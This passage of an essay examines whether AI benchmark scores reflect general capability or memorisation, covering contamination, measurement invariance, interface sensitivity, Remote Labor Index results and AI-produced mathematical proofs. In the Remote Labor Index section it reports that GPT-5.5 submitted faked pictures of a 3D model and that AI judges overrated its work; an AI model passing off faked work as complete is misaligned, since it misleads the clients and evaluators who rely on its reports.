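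Kearns fitted a plain factor model and a structured one to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multiple-choice reasoning puzzles. In the plain model, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the plain model was an artefact of model size.

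The results don't support this explanation well. Kearns also fitted a version with the curved relationship but without model size, and its largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the dominant factor had disappeared before size entered the model. Size also explained slightly less than half of the differences on that factor. A factor that follows size could still be a real ability if larger models are more capable.

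The test of prediction is more useful. Kearns withheld one subtask at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. The lowest 80% of scores on the withheld subtask then showed how it depended on those capabilities, and Kearns used this to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone. (These are errors on a transformed scale, not percentage points.)

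A model's scores on other subtasks evidently predict its score on a given subtask much better than its size alone does. The advantage over principal components is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single subtask. All 19 subtasks also come from one public benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, and share one answer format. A model that had trained on that benchmark could do well on all of them, and the prediction would still succeed.

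### When a test favours one developer's models

Comparing people's abilities from their test scores requires a condition that psychologists call measurement invariance. A maths exam full of long word problems violates it, because a pupil who is still learning the language will score lower than an equally good mathematician who speaks it fluently. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, give the formal definition, due to Meredith:

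F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Among test-takers with the same ability ξ, the distribution F of test scores X must be the same for every group g.

For AI benchmarks, the groups could be developers with different training data. Suppose three developers have models of the same ability f, but the developers prepared differently for a maths test:

| Preparation | Score | Score if f = 0 | Score if f = 1 |
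|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 + 20f | 50 | 70 |
| Practice on similar problems | 65 + 20f | 65 | 85 |
| Memorised most of the test | 90 + 4f | 90 | 94 |

Practice adds 15 points at every level of ability. The loading is still 20, so score differences between two models from that developer still reflect differences in ability, but comparisons with the unprepared developer's models are off by 15 points. Psychologists use the term metric invariance for this weaker condition, in which loadings are equal but starting points may differ. Memorisation violates even this condition, because the score then barely depends on ability.

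An evaluator can detect that a developer has practised for only a few tests, since models that match on the other tests will differ on those. If the developer has practised for every test in the collection, there is no unaffected test to compare with, and the analysis will attribute the higher scores to ability, as it did with model C.

Exposure seems to vary between models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that are not in their input. In ordinary attempts at 63 coding tasks, it found possible recall of hidden test requirements on nine tasks for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and one for the earlier Kimi-K3. It also reports that scores fell by 13.3 and 15.8 points when another group changed the requirements or starting code of familiar tasks, though changing a task can also make it harder.

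A new test can avoid some of this. *GIM* (2026) compared ability estimates from its public and private questions for 47 model configurations. The estimates correlated at about 0.97, and no model did noticeably better on the public questions. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised GIM's public questions. It is little evidence about whether they had trained on similar questions, since that would help equally with both sets.

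The choice of tests may explain why estimates of the gap between open and closed models differ. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. CAISI (2026) puts DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, about eight months behind, using a collection that includes non-public tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported, the model looks only about two months behind.

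CAISI also combines its results into one capability estimate per model, using a formula from educational testing:

P(model i completes task j) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[−(θᵢ − δⱼ)])

where θ is capability and δ is difficulty. Each task has a single difficulty for all models, so the formula assumes measurement invariance. If a developer has trained on a task, the task is easier for its models, and the formula counts the difference as extra capability.

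### Predicting an unfamiliar test

Epoch AI suggests a way to test whether benchmark scores reflect one general ability or many skills that developers have trained separately. It involves finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general component. A model's position on ordinary benchmarks should predict its score if there is one general ability, but should predict it poorly if the skills are separate and nobody has trained for this one. The models should come from about the same time, because a wide range of release dates produces a high correlation between almost any two benchmarks.

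Testing models on unusual tasks is difficult because outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make general capability look narrower than it is.

Predictions of new results on familiar kinds of task have been fairly good. Zhu withheld four benchmarks of professional and agentic work one at a time, and the average of the other 11 benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores on the withheld one. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, but did worse with a different family of prediction methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which summarises the research behind Epoch AI's index, compared its capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete. The estimates explained about 75% of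 the variation in time horizons, while single benchmarks explained a median of 62%.

Combining scores helps with prediction, but two measures may agree because of how their benchmarks were designed. Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons both show an acceleration in 2024. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this could be an artefact common to both, because designers build benchmarks around the models of the day.

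CAISI's private coding test, PortBench, comes closer to what is needed. In it, a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language. CAISI ran four models on it and on the public SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by seven points on the public test, SWE-bench Verified, and by 34 on the private one. A simpler explanation than contamination is that SWE-bench Verified no longer separates strong models well, since GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same pattern and the four models rank in the same order on both tests. The matching order also supports a common factor, though there are only four models and rewriting code is a common task for them.

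Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested models on Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game in which a player explores a wilderness. The models received the rules and played up to 30 times, with instructions to take notes and learn from mistakes. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored far below an experienced human's 20 out of 21, and none showed clear improvement with practice. The models also tried few different decks, although the choice of deck can double the maximum score.

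Epoch AI concluded that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions". The lack of learning supports this, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still avoided the game's main form of damage much better than random play would. They also outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 from the year before. The estimates are noisy, but some general improvement apparently carried over to a game that developers probably hadn't trained for.

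The result was also soon out of date. In October, Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page reported that GPT-6 Astra had earned a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. Finding the strongest card is part of playing well, so this was a real success under the rules at the time, but it is weaker evidence of the broad tactical skill that the benchmark was meant to require.

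GPT-6 Astra's results elsewhere fit a single factor less well. On a coding index from Artificial Analysis (2026), it scored 62, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and only two points ahead of Claude Opus 5. But on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, it scored about twice as high as Opus 5 in the standard harness. Even within the coding index, Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 19 points on one component and trailed it by four on another.

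A smooth factor may also poorly describe how models handle unfamiliar games. ARC Prize observed that frontier models' play is closer to all or nothing. Once a model has worked out a game's mechanics, it generally needs about as many actions as a person does. This is hard to explain by memorised moves, but it also means a model's average score on familiar tests may poorly predict whether it will work out the next game.

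## Does the cause of a high score matter if the agent does the job?

A company that wants an agent for a single job has little reason to ask how the agent would do elsewhere. Suppose an online shop trains an agent on its own pages, then tests it on 500 new instructions picked at random from real customers' requests, and the agent completes 70% of them. If next month's customers want the same kinds of thing and the shop doesn't change its pages, the agent should complete about 70% of their requests too. This holds whatever mix of understanding and habit the agent relies on, because the test was a random sample of the kind of work it will do.

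The cause of a high score doesn't seem to matter to a company that uses the agent under the same conditions as the benchmark. AgentLM's WebShop score collapsed when Gu and colleagues renamed two actions, but the agent would still get its original score in a shop that keeps the original names.

A change of names can also be easy to handle. The shop could put an adapter between the agent and the new pages to translate the old names into the new ones. This is much less work than retraining the agent.

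The argument doesn't cover recall of the test tasks themselves. Suppose the agent scored 70%, but 20 of those percentage points came from memorised answers to tasks it could not otherwise have completed. New customers send new instructions, which those answers don't help with, so the agent would complete only about 50% of them. Interface habits would still help with new instructions until the interface changes.

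### Fitting the tools to the model

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, take the practical view a step further. Small models often call tools that don't exist, because they expect a different name from the one in the schema. Instead of training the model to accept the schema's names, Lee and colleagues change the names to ones the model expects. Their method, PA-Tool, has three steps:

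1. The model reads a description of the tool and suggests a name, 32 times, with some randomness.
2. Software gives each suggestion a score, which is the number of other suggestions that nearly match it. Two names nearly match if the number of single-character edits between them is at most 0.2 times the length of the longest suggestion.
3. The suggestion with the highest score becomes the tool's new name. In a tie, the winner is the one closest to the name the model gives when there is no randomness.

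For example, a model might suggest "get_weather" twice, "get_weathers" once and "fetch_forecast" once. The longest name has 14 characters, so the limit is 2.8 edits. Each weather name has two near matches and "fetch_forecast" has none, so the tool gets one of the weather names.

The score in step 2 comes from research on contamination, where a cluster of near-identical outputs is a sign that a model has memorised something. Lee and colleagues use the score to find memorised names.

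On MetaTool, which tests whether a model picks the right tool, the new names raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy at recognising that no tool was suitable from 43.6% to 60.6%. Llama 3.1 8B made 80% fewer calls to invented tools. On tasks that needed several tools, its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 88.3%, above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 85.1% with the original names.

Familiarity may not explain all of this, because the new names were also clearer. "Figlet", a tool that turns text into decorative lettering, became "ascii_converter". In a blind comparison, people preferred the new names in just over half of their responses and the old names in about a tenth. Two annotators also renamed the tools by hand, aiming only for intuitive names. On the test of recognising that no tool was suitable, their names raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 53.5% to 63.5%, while PA-Tool's names raised it to 66.0%.

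The benefit was much smaller on whole tasks. In τ-bench's retail section, the largest gain among four small models was from 6.8% to 9.7%. Larger models also gained less on average, since they seldom invent tool names. Renaming is an easy improvement for a company that has to use a small model, but it can't give the model the other skills the job needs.

### The same models in a chatbot

The practical view depends on the test resembling the agent's real use, and small differences are easy to overlook. Developers usually test a model through its API, the connection other software uses, while most people use it in a chatbot. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the two routes for seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems.

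They sent identical questions from nine benchmarks by both routes, five times each, between March and May 2026. Six benchmarks covered general knowledge and reasoning. The others tested social bias, knowledge across many fields, and sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. They entered every question in a new chat in a fresh browser, with memory and personalisation off. They also turned off web search and other tools, except in Gemini, where they could only ask the model not to search. They submitted each question by both routes within seconds of each other, in case a provider updated its model during the study.

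Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chatbot, with a standard error of 1.1. The API's answers were also more consistent. Two runs of the same question gave the same result, right or wrong, 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% in the chatbot. The table gives the API's advantage in points for six of the systems.

| System | Accuracy | Consistency |
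|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Rankings differed more between the API and the chatbot than scores did. The correlation between a benchmark's API ranking and its chatbot ranking averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API (92.4% to 87.3%) but lost to it in the chatbot (88.3% to 89.0%). Much of the change in rankings happened where the systems were nearly tied. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where all of them scored between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on the knowledge test, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. With scores as close as MMLU's, two runs through the same route might also produce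 different rankings.

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the API. Adding publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the chatbots', but the average accuracy gap, ignoring direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness of the output had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight tests. The cause may be something outsiders can't see, such as the chatbots and the API sometimes using different versions of a model.

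A memorised answer should help equally through the API or the chatbot, so the gap does not measure memorisation. It shows that a score can change even when the questions, the grading and, as far as outsiders can tell, the model stay the same. The average change was small compared with the losses of 20 points or more that renaming caused in some trained agents. A company could reasonably use the API scores as a rough guide to the chatbot, but not to choose between two models a few points apart. The study used short questions with tools turned off, so the gap for agents could be larger or smaller.

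### Buying an agent for unfamiliar software

The cause of a score matters much more to a company whose software the agent has never used. Suppose each task an agent completes saves the company $5, and each failure costs $6 to put right. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time is worth

0.70 × $5 − 0.30 × $6 = $1.70 per task

If 30 of those 70 points came from habits that don't work in the company's software, the real success rate is 40%, and the agent loses $1.60 per task. If the company instead rejects an agent that scored 40% but would have succeeded 70% of the time, it gives up $1.70 per task. Faulty tests or an awkward tool schema could produce a score that low, since such flaws can still lower current models' scores considerably.

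A company can avoid both errors by testing the agent on the company's own work. Epoch AI did this with tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch AI applies to human work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested on such tasks met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general capability index.

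The company doesn't need to separate understanding from habit in a trial like this, which supports the practical view. But the results apply only to the software and tasks tested, so the company would need another trial after a major redesign.

### Forecasting progress

A forecaster can tolerate an inflated score more easily if the inflation stays constant. Suppose the best agent really completes 30% of some type of task, and this rises by 10 points a year. It will reach 80% in five years. If memorisation adds 10 points to every year's score, the forecaster sees 40% rising by 10 points a year and predicts four years. If the inflation starts at 10 points and grows by 10 points a year, the forecaster sees 40% rising by 20 points a year and predicts two years.

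OpenAI described this kind of inflation when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, writing that improvements "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark".

Faulty tests can have the opposite effect and make progress appear to stall. A model that solved every task in the benchmark except the 82 that OpenAI found seriously faulty would score 83.6%. A forecaster who saw the top score rise more slowly at about 80% could have concluded that coding ability was levelling off, when the scores were approaching a limit set by the faulty tests.

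### Judging whether a model is dangerous

OpenAI also says that tracking and forecasting models' software-engineering ability is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. An inflated score could lead a developer to restrict a model that is less capable than it appears. It could also hide a later gain in real skill, because scores that memorisation has already pushed close to the maximum can't rise much further.

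In a safety evaluation, a score that is too low is probably a worse error than one that is too high, because a developer might release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. A model can score too low because it depends on a particular interface. Renaming AgentLM's shopping actions made its score collapse, but Tajdini and colleagues restored it without any new shopping demonstrations. If the skill had been dangerous, the low score would have been falsely reassuring, because someone who wanted to misuse the model could also have retrained it or written an adapter. A safety evaluator should therefore try several interfaces and pay most attention to the best result, while a buyer should look at the result in the interface they will use.

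A model that remembers a published method of breaking into a program can use it against anyone who hasn't fixed the flaw. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model could help an attacker should therefore count successes that come from memory. Those successes are much weaker evidence that the model can find new flaws, and the two abilities may call for different safeguards.

### Paid work that nobody can look up

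Memorisation explains some of current models' success, but there is good evidence that it doesn't explain all of it, which makes these decisions harder. Some of this evidence comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which collects 240 freelance projects, mostly from professionals on Upwork. The projects include architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

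An agent receives the client's brief and any input files and must produce the finished work. Three people compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Only 10 projects are public, and none of the descriptions can be found by searching.

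The best agent at launch, Manus, scored 2.5%, which is about six projects. Some agents delivered eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes, or drew a house that looked different between views. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that AI systems were far from being able to do most remote work.

Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. The rise came only partly from better models. The new harness included a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable also had a budget of up to $150 per project, against $50 for the other models. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page listed scores of 41.3% for that model, 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

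Recall of the test projects is unlikely to explain this rise. The developers of a closed model may see the briefs when someone tests it, but the agents never receive the professionals' finished work. Some of that work is partly visible online, but the researchers block those sites. The developers could have trained their models on similar freelance projects, but the agents would still have to apply what they learned to new briefs and files, as a human freelancer does.

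Human grading also makes empty or faked work less likely to pass. In July, AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's score by a factor of nearly three. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the 3D model itself.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have general skills that let it do new jobs too. This condition matters because an AI that had overfitted to existing jobs could also get a perfect score on the index. The index leaves out work that involves talking to a client or managing a team, so a perfect score would not mean that an AI could do all remote work.

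### A proof that no training set contained

Open mathematical problems are even stronger evidence, because nobody has an answer for a model to memorise. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, for example, is about the diameter of polyhedra, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The diameter is the smallest number of edges that is always enough to travel from one corner to any other, which is three for a cube.

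Hirsch asked whether the diameter is always at most n − d, where n is the number of flat sides and d the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, so its limit is 3, which is exactly its diameter. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a counterexample with a diameter about 5% over the limit. Mathematicians then concentrated on a weaker conjecture, that the diameter is always at most some polynomial in n and d, such as n²d.

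Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls trying to settle this version in an open online collaboration that began in 2010. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-produced disproof that constructs a family of polyhedra whose diameters grow faster than any polynomial. Lean, a program that checks each logical step of a proof, has verified the disproof.

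A model could not have succeeded by repeating what experts believed, either. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some researchers expected the conjecture to be true, others expected it to be false, and most wouldn't have bet on either. A lucky guess would not have produced a proof. A computer also could not have found the counterexample by trying shapes one at a time, since Huiberts reports that the smallest one in the construction has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions.

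This is not an isolated case. OpenAI released a proof of the sunflower conjecture, another problem that Kalai had put to an online collaboration, on the same day. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. (It also reports that they translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, in 30 hours. That is impressive, but weaker evidence on this point, because the original proof was already public.)

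A single new proof refutes the claim that models only repeat memorised answers. The system that wrote it must have learned definitions and techniques from its training data, as mathematicians learn them from books, but it combined them into a proof that the data didn't contain. The proof doesn't show how often the system succeeds, because a list of solved problems leaves out the failed attempts.

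### From capability to a particular score

A model that can solve new problems can still use memory on old ones, as GPT-5.2 did with Django's edit_only parameter. If a model scores 70% on a fixed benchmark, we can't infer how many of those 70 points came from memory just because it has also solved an open problem. We can't infer this from its Remote Labor Index score either, because that benchmark uses different tasks.

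Such evidence does affect how much a high score should change someone's mind. In the earlier Bayesian example, a high score raised the probability of capability from 50% to 67% if an incapable agent had a 50% chance of having memorised the benchmark. Suppose instead that success on new problems of the same kind has already raised that probability to 90%. With the same chance of memorisation, a high score gives

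0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.50) ≈ 0.95

The final probability is much higher than before, but the benchmark has added only five points to it.
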